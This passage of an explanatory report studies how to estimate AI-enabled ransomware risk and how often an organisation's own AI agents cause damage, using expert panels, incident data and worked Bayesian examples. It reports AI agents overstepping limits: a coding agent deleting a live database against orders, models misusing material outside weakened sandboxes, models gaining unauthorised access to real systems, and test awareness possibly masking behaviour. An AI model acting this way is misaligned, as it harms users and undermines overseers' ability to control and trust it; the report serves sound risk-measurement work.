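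Many bad estimators would probably pass these tests, because a hidden benchmark score usually lies between visible ones, and a model that knows which AI systems are stronger can place it fairly well. A model estimating how many ransomware groups will exist has no such scores to guide it. On CyberGym, the calibration gap was largest when the hidden system was better than every system shown, which is the situation most like estimating the effects of future AI. Lorenz and Fritz ran these tests with a single round of answers, so the results don't show whether the summary and revision help.

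In Cooke's terms, questions about benchmark scores are seed questions from a neighbouring field, because they test knowledge of AI systems, while the uncertain part of the risk estimate is about criminals.

The panels also met another necessary condition, which is that estimates respond to evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell from above 0.9 to −0.22 and −0.40. Guessing the average of the visible scores gives a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average. But estimates can respond too much. In a similar exercise on sea levels, Lorenz and Fritz told GPT-5.1 that recent ice loss had differed from the earlier trend by 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres per ice sheet, less than the measurement error. Its median estimate for 2300 under strong warming dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimetres.

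A model's agreement with human experts is weak evidence of its accuracy when nobody has checked the experts' accuracy. On the pilot's malware question, GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of group A on average, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. At least one human group must therefore have been wrong by 8.3 points or more on average. Matching group A is good evidence of accuracy only if group A was the more accurate group, and no one knows whether it was. The models may also have learned from the same reports and articles as the experts, in which case they would share the experts' mistakes.

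### Whether incident data could score the estimates

No one seems to have published a comparison of the 2025 uplift estimates with later incidents, but the researchers compared their baseline with ransom payments. The baseline implies about $20 million a year in ransoms for the ten groups, or roughly $200,000 per member. They estimated that about 3,000 people work as affiliates, so the worldwide total would be $600 million if all earned the same. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments for 2024.

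The match gives some support to the scenario's earnings per criminal, but it can't show whether the number of groups is right. With 40 groups instead of ten, the scenario's ransoms and its share of the 3,000 people would both be four times as high, so the worldwide total would still be $600 million.

LockBit's record provides another rough check on the baseline. LockBit had 190 affiliates and about 2,500 victims over four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. The baseline implies 13 successful attacks per group. The figures may be compatible, since many affiliates are only one or two people, but the baseline could also be several times too high.

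The uplift is harder to check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly statistics show none, this would be significant evidence against the model. In one scenario, a tenfold rise from $102 million would add about $900 million, or 4% of the cybercrime losses that the FBI recorded in 2025. Those losses have been growing by more than that each year anyway, so the general statistics are too coarse to show the predicted rise.

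At the baseline success rate, the 12,000 attempts the human experts estimated would produce about 770 successful attacks a year instead of 128. Insurers and incident-response firms could detect an increase that large if they recorded the victim's size, how the attackers got in, and whether they both stole and encrypted data. The best Cybench score had reached 82% by the end of 2025, so the estimates for the most capable AI may soon apply, if they don't already.

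Even then, if attacks stayed level, the experts could have been wrong, AI companies' safeguards could have worked, or companies could have fixed their software faster. The estimates don't account for the last two possibilities because they assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. The language model's estimates would also be hard to disprove because their ranges are so wide. Its 90% range for yearly damage runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion with late-2025 AI, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion with AI that can solve the hardest tasks. Damage of $200 million, only twice the estimate without AI, would fit both ranges.

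Some factors could be tested by experiment instead of waiting for incidents. In trials like those Di Tizio and colleagues proposed, researchers could randomly give AI to some of the teams attacking a test network and compare the success rates with the experts' estimates. This would work for steps such as gaining administrator rights, though only with AI that already exists. The trials would not show how many criminals will start attacking companies or how often they will try, which are the numbers the panels disagreed on most.

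## Whether these track records carry over to AI agents

An organisation's own AI agents can do damage without any attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, although its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. Lemkin recovered the data, but others may not be able to. An organisation that gives agents access to its files or payment systems therefore needs to know how often they will do damage and how much that damage will cost.

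In some ways this should be easier to estimate than ransomware. The agent works on the organisation's own systems, which can log everything it does, and nobody has to guess how many criminals there are. The argument for using the same methods as for other security risks has five premises:

1. Past tasks resemble future ones.
2. The organisation counts the tasks or hours its agents run.
3. People notice and record damaging actions.
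4. Failures are independent of one another.
5. Experts learn the results soon enough to improve.

If all five hold, the organisation can start with an expert estimate and correct it as its own records accumulate.

### One damaging action in 10,000 tasks

Suppose experts expect one damaging action per 10,000 tasks, and the organisation gives their estimate the same weight as 10,000 tasks of evidence. It is then reasoning as if it had already seen one damaging action in 10,000 tasks. If the agent runs another 30,000 tasks without doing any damage, the new estimate is

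(1 + 0) / (10,000 + 30,000) = 1 in 40,000

Then the developer releases a new version of the model. The organisation decides that only a tenth of its record is relevant to the new version, so the 30,000 tasks count as 3,000:

(1 + 0) / (10,000 + 3,000) = 1 in 13,000

At a million tasks a year, the first estimate implies 25 damaging actions and the second implies 77. The difference comes entirely from a judgment about how similar the two versions are.

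The experts' number also still matters after 30,000 tasks without a damaging action. If they had said one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, with the same weight, the updated estimate would be 0.1/40,000, or one in 400,000, instead of one in 40,000. The clean record divides both estimates by four, so they remain ten times apart. Three damaging actions in the 30,000 tasks would have brought them much closer, to one in 10,000 for the experts' actual number and one in 12,900 for the lower one.

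A record of 30,000 tasks without damage is good evidence against a high rate of damage. If the true rate were one in 10,000 tasks, the agent would have such a record only 5% of the time. The chance rises to 47% at a rate of one in 40,000 and 93% at one in 400,000, so the record is only weak evidence for the lower of those two rates over the higher.

### Whether past tasks resemble future ones

New model versions arrive quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. Mythos 5.1 came out between those dates.

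Anthropic has tested how these versions behave when a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, has a hole in it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes one of these tests, Siren, which gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something useful, such as a password or a file, just outside. "Misuse" means using that material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results alongside those of a separate escape test.

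| Model | Used outside material (separate test, over 1,800 scenarios) | Misused outside material (Siren, over 1,700 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not reported | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

On the separate test, the rate fell by a factor of more than 12 in five months, so an organisation that applied its Mythos 5 estimate to Mythos 5.2 could be far too pessimistic. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better, though its researchers suspect that training on boundaries helped. This makes it hard to predict whether the next version will keep the improvement.

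New versions can also get worse in some ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. An old track record may therefore predict some kinds of failure much better than others, and a single "relevance" figure for that record would hide the difference.

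The harm from a failure may change too. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 81.3% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). O'Rahilly and Kaviani warn that more capable models get better at escaping a sandbox and can do more serious things once outside. Damaging actions could become rarer while the average one becomes more harmful.

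Giving the old record less weight is the right response if the organisation doesn't know whether the new version is safer, but it makes less sense if tests show a large improvement. In the example, giving the record less weight raised the risk estimate from one in 40,000 to one in 13,000, even though a clean record with a worse model should, if anything, be reassuring about a better one.

Instructions and permissions can matter even more than the model version. Anthropic added six rules to the agent's standing instructions, including one to stop and report when a task needs something the agent doesn't have. These rules made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Mythos 5's misuse rate fell from 25.8% to 0.1% when the rules were combined with a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and automatic checks on the agent's actions. That drop was much bigger than the change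 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Anthropic removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, the rate at which five of the six models reached outside fell by 23 to 26 percentage points. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six points. A useful reference class therefore has to match the agent's instructions and permissions as well as its version, and an organisation that rewrites those instructions can no longer rely fully on its earlier record.

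### What test rates say about ordinary work

Anthropic designed these scenarios to tempt the models and ran them without the safeguards in its products, and it warns against reading the percentages as real-world probabilities. Other tests give different rates for the same model. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In one, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The rate in these tests was 21%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 35%.

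Rates in monitored use are much lower than in tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around permissions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single responses from the model) it monitored. The same model's misuse rate in Siren was more than a thousand times as high. The two figures measure different behaviour in different units, so the ratio can't be used to convert one into the other, but it shows how badly wrong an estimate could be if an organisation put a test rate straight into a risk model.

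Even a perfect test result would not establish a rate as low as one in 10,000. If a model misuses nothing in 1,700 independent scenarios, the true rate in scenarios like those could still be as high as one in 570, at 95% confidence. Siren's scenarios aren't independent, though. They share 26 sandboxes, with about 65 scenarios in each, and a model that misses the hole in a sandbox once may miss it every time.

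Another problem, AISI warns, is that an agent that has worked out it is being evaluated "may no longer behave as it would in a typical deployment". In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts from an automated audit, a judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

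Test awareness could matter a great deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 also treated 43% of the escape scenarios as tests and behaved well in all of them. Its overall 3.1% would then come entirely from the other 57%, where the rate would be 5.4%. If the scenarios it treated as tests were no more tempting than the rest, its rate without test awareness would also be 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. But those scenarios may be more tempting, since a password lying just outside a sandbox is both tempting and suspicious. If the model would otherwise have used outside material in all of them, its rate would be 46%, which is worse than Mythos 5's.

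### Counting tasks and opportunities

Logs make it easy to count what an agent does, but the organisation still has to choose a unit for the rate. A rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that the agent works around permissions in as many as one task in 200, if each task takes 50 completions. A rate per hour depends on the agent's speed, because an agent that works twice as fast has twice as many chances per hour to delete something.

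Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a rate can depend on its denominator. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

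Anthropic found three of the incidents in about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and found four incidents in total, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mostly because such an incident was hardly possible in most of the added transcripts.

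If an office's AI agent had permission to delete files in only 1,000 of its 30,000 tasks, its clean record is weak evidence of how often it will delete the wrong ones. An organisation that plans to give the agent wider permissions should count only those 1,000 tasks.

Even the lower of Anthropic's rates can't be used to predict how often an agent that processes invoices would misbehave. Anthropic considers the misbehaviour in these incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says its products have safeguards that the evaluations lacked.

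### Whether anyone notices

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. So even a developer with complete logs and a strong reason to search them took seven months to find the incident.

The wider search began with a scan that flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. It found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to estimate reliably how often the search misses one. A search with only a 70% chance of catching each incident would still find all four 24% of the time.

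In the worked example, if monitoring catches only half of all damaging actions, 30,000 apparently clean tasks count as 15,000, and the risk estimate rises from one in 40,000 to one in 25,000. An organisation can measure its detection rate by planting harmless copies of damaging actions in its logs and counting how many its reviewers find.

Public databases are less useful for estimating rates. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news, and editors group them into incidents with details such as who developed and used the system. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches news articles automatically. Both show what kinds of failure happen, which makes them worth reading for a team writing scenarios. But they don't count the tasks that went well, they often lack the model version and permissions, and they miss failures that companies don't disclose.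 A rise in entries could come from more failures, more agents or more interest from journalists.

New reporting laws will fill little of this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The term covers only severe cases, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

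These laws may produce the first official counts of severe failures, which would be valuable because a single organisation will never see enough of them to estimate how often they happen. The laws won't help much with deleted databases, because the duties fall on developers, not the companies that use their agents, and an ordinary deletion would not qualify.

Insurance claims could be a better source, but some insurers are becoming less willing to cover damage by AI agents. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Where an exclusion applies, the insurer doesn't pay for damage by an agent and probably keeps no record of it. Armilla, a company offering cover through Lloyd's of London, took a different approach in 2025. It assesses an AI system before insuring it, and the policy pays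 for losses if performance later falls below the assessed level. The assessment provides a written estimate to compare with later results, which most organisations lack.

### Failures with a common cause

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so for estimating a rate they are closer to one failure than to four. Agents are especially prone to failures that share a cause, because an organisation may run thousands of copies of one model with the same instructions. An ambiguous instruction that leads one copy to delete the wrong files can lead all of them to do it.

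A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when an agent's failures are not independent. For example, an agent might run 1,000 tasks a day and do no damage except on one day in 1,000, when a faulty update makes it do damage in 10% of its tasks. In the long run, it would average one damaging action per 10,000 tasks, as the experts expected.

If failures were independent, the chance of 30 clean days at that rate would be only 5%. When failures come from faulty updates, the chance is 97%. The 30,000 tasks therefore provide almost no evidence against the experts' estimate, and cutting it to one in 40,000 would be a mistake. The record contains 30 observations of whether an update was faulty, and repeating the task 1,000 times a day adds very little. When an update is faulty, the organisation will have to deal with about 100 damaging actions at once.

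An organisation can reduce this dependence by giving each new version or set of instructions to a few agents before the rest. This limits the damage from a faulty update and makes the records more informative, because each small release is a separate test.

### Whether experts can learn in time

Forecasters can get quick feedback on frequent agent failures, which they can't get on ransomware. Telling a rate of two damaging actions per 10,000 tasks from a rate of five takes about 20,000 tasks, or 20 days at 1,000 tasks a day. This estimate uses the same method that gave 190 firm-years for telling apart yearly incident rates of 2% and 5%. Someone who forecasts the number of failed or reversed tasks each week could soon have as many scored forecasts as a weather forecaster, as long as the failures are mostly independent and someone notices them.

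Rare failures are still just as hard to learn from. An organisation needs about 20 million tasks to tell a rate of two damaging actions per ten million tasks from a rate of five. At the same pace, that takes more than 50 years, and the organisation will have replaced the model many times by then.

Near misses, such as agents reaching outside a sandbox, are an unreliable basis for predicting misuse because the share that ends in misuse can change sharply between versions, as the Siren results show. Mythos 5 misused outside material in 25.8% of scenarios, so at least that share of the scenarios in which it reached outside ended in misuse. The newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios and misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%, so the share was at most about 8%. An expert who applied Mythos 5's share to the newer models would have predicted at least three times as much misuse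 as occurred.

No one seems to have published scores for experts' forecasts of the damage an organisation's own AI agents will cause. Most of the AI forecasts that have come due were about capabilities, and the panels on AI-assisted attacks estimated what criminals would do. Neither record is much help in judging whether an expert can predict how often an invoicing agent will pay the wrong supplier. An organisation could find out within a few months by recording its experts' weekly forecasts and scoring them.

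### Whether the numbers should decide

Developers mostly express the risk from their models in words such as "low", for which nobody can calculate a Brier score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that certain harms are "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes" and asks what test result would have triggered the next biology threshold, though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

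In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung make the case for risk thresholds, which are numerical limits on acceptable risk. One might be, for instance, that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model is able to do, because people care about capabilities mainly for the harm they could lead to. But they think risk estimates are too unreliable to base decisions on directly, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

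The worked example shows why they are cautious. Suppose an organisation allows at most one damaging action per 20,000 tasks. Its agent passes if the old record counts in full, which gives a rate of one in 40,000, and fails if the record counts at a tenth, which gives one in 13,000. A manager who wants to keep the agent running can therefore choose the discount that allows it. Fixing the discount before a new version arrives would prevent this, but the discount could still be wrong.

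In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They say forecasters have no reference class of past cases and no theory like the one astronomers use to calculate the probability of an asteroid impact. Forecasters must therefore use subjective judgment, and nobody can measure their skill at predicting events so rare. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of estimates that reasonable people can reject.

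Most of these reasons are much weaker for frequent, small failures by agents. An organisation with 30,000 logged tasks has a reference class, although new versions and permissions make it less relevant. It can also check its forecasters' accuracy within weeks. No theory predicts how often an agent will delete the wrong file, but insurers set car premiums without such a theory by using accident counts. The objection about freedom hardly applies when a company decides what its own software may do, but it does apply if the agent handles other people's money or medical records.

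Many decisions about agents also don't need a precise number. If a damaging action costs $50,000 on average, the expected damage per task is $1.25 at a rate of one in 40,000, $3.85 at one in 13,000 and $5 at the experts' original estimate of one in 10,000. An agent that saves $20 of staff time per task is worth using at any of these rates, while one that saves $2 is worth using only at the lowest.

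The $50,000 average is much less reliable than the frequency, because incident costs probably have a heavy tail. If one damaging action in 1,000 also destroyed the backups and cost $100 million, that would add $100,000 to the average cost and triple the expected damage per task. At one damaging action per 40,000 tasks, such a disaster would happen once in 40 million tasks, so the organisation's 30,000 clean tasks contain almost no information about it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections about missing reference classes and untested forecasters apply almost fully to this part of the estimate. The organisation would benefit more from keeping backups that the agent can't reach than from a better estimate of how often it will need them.
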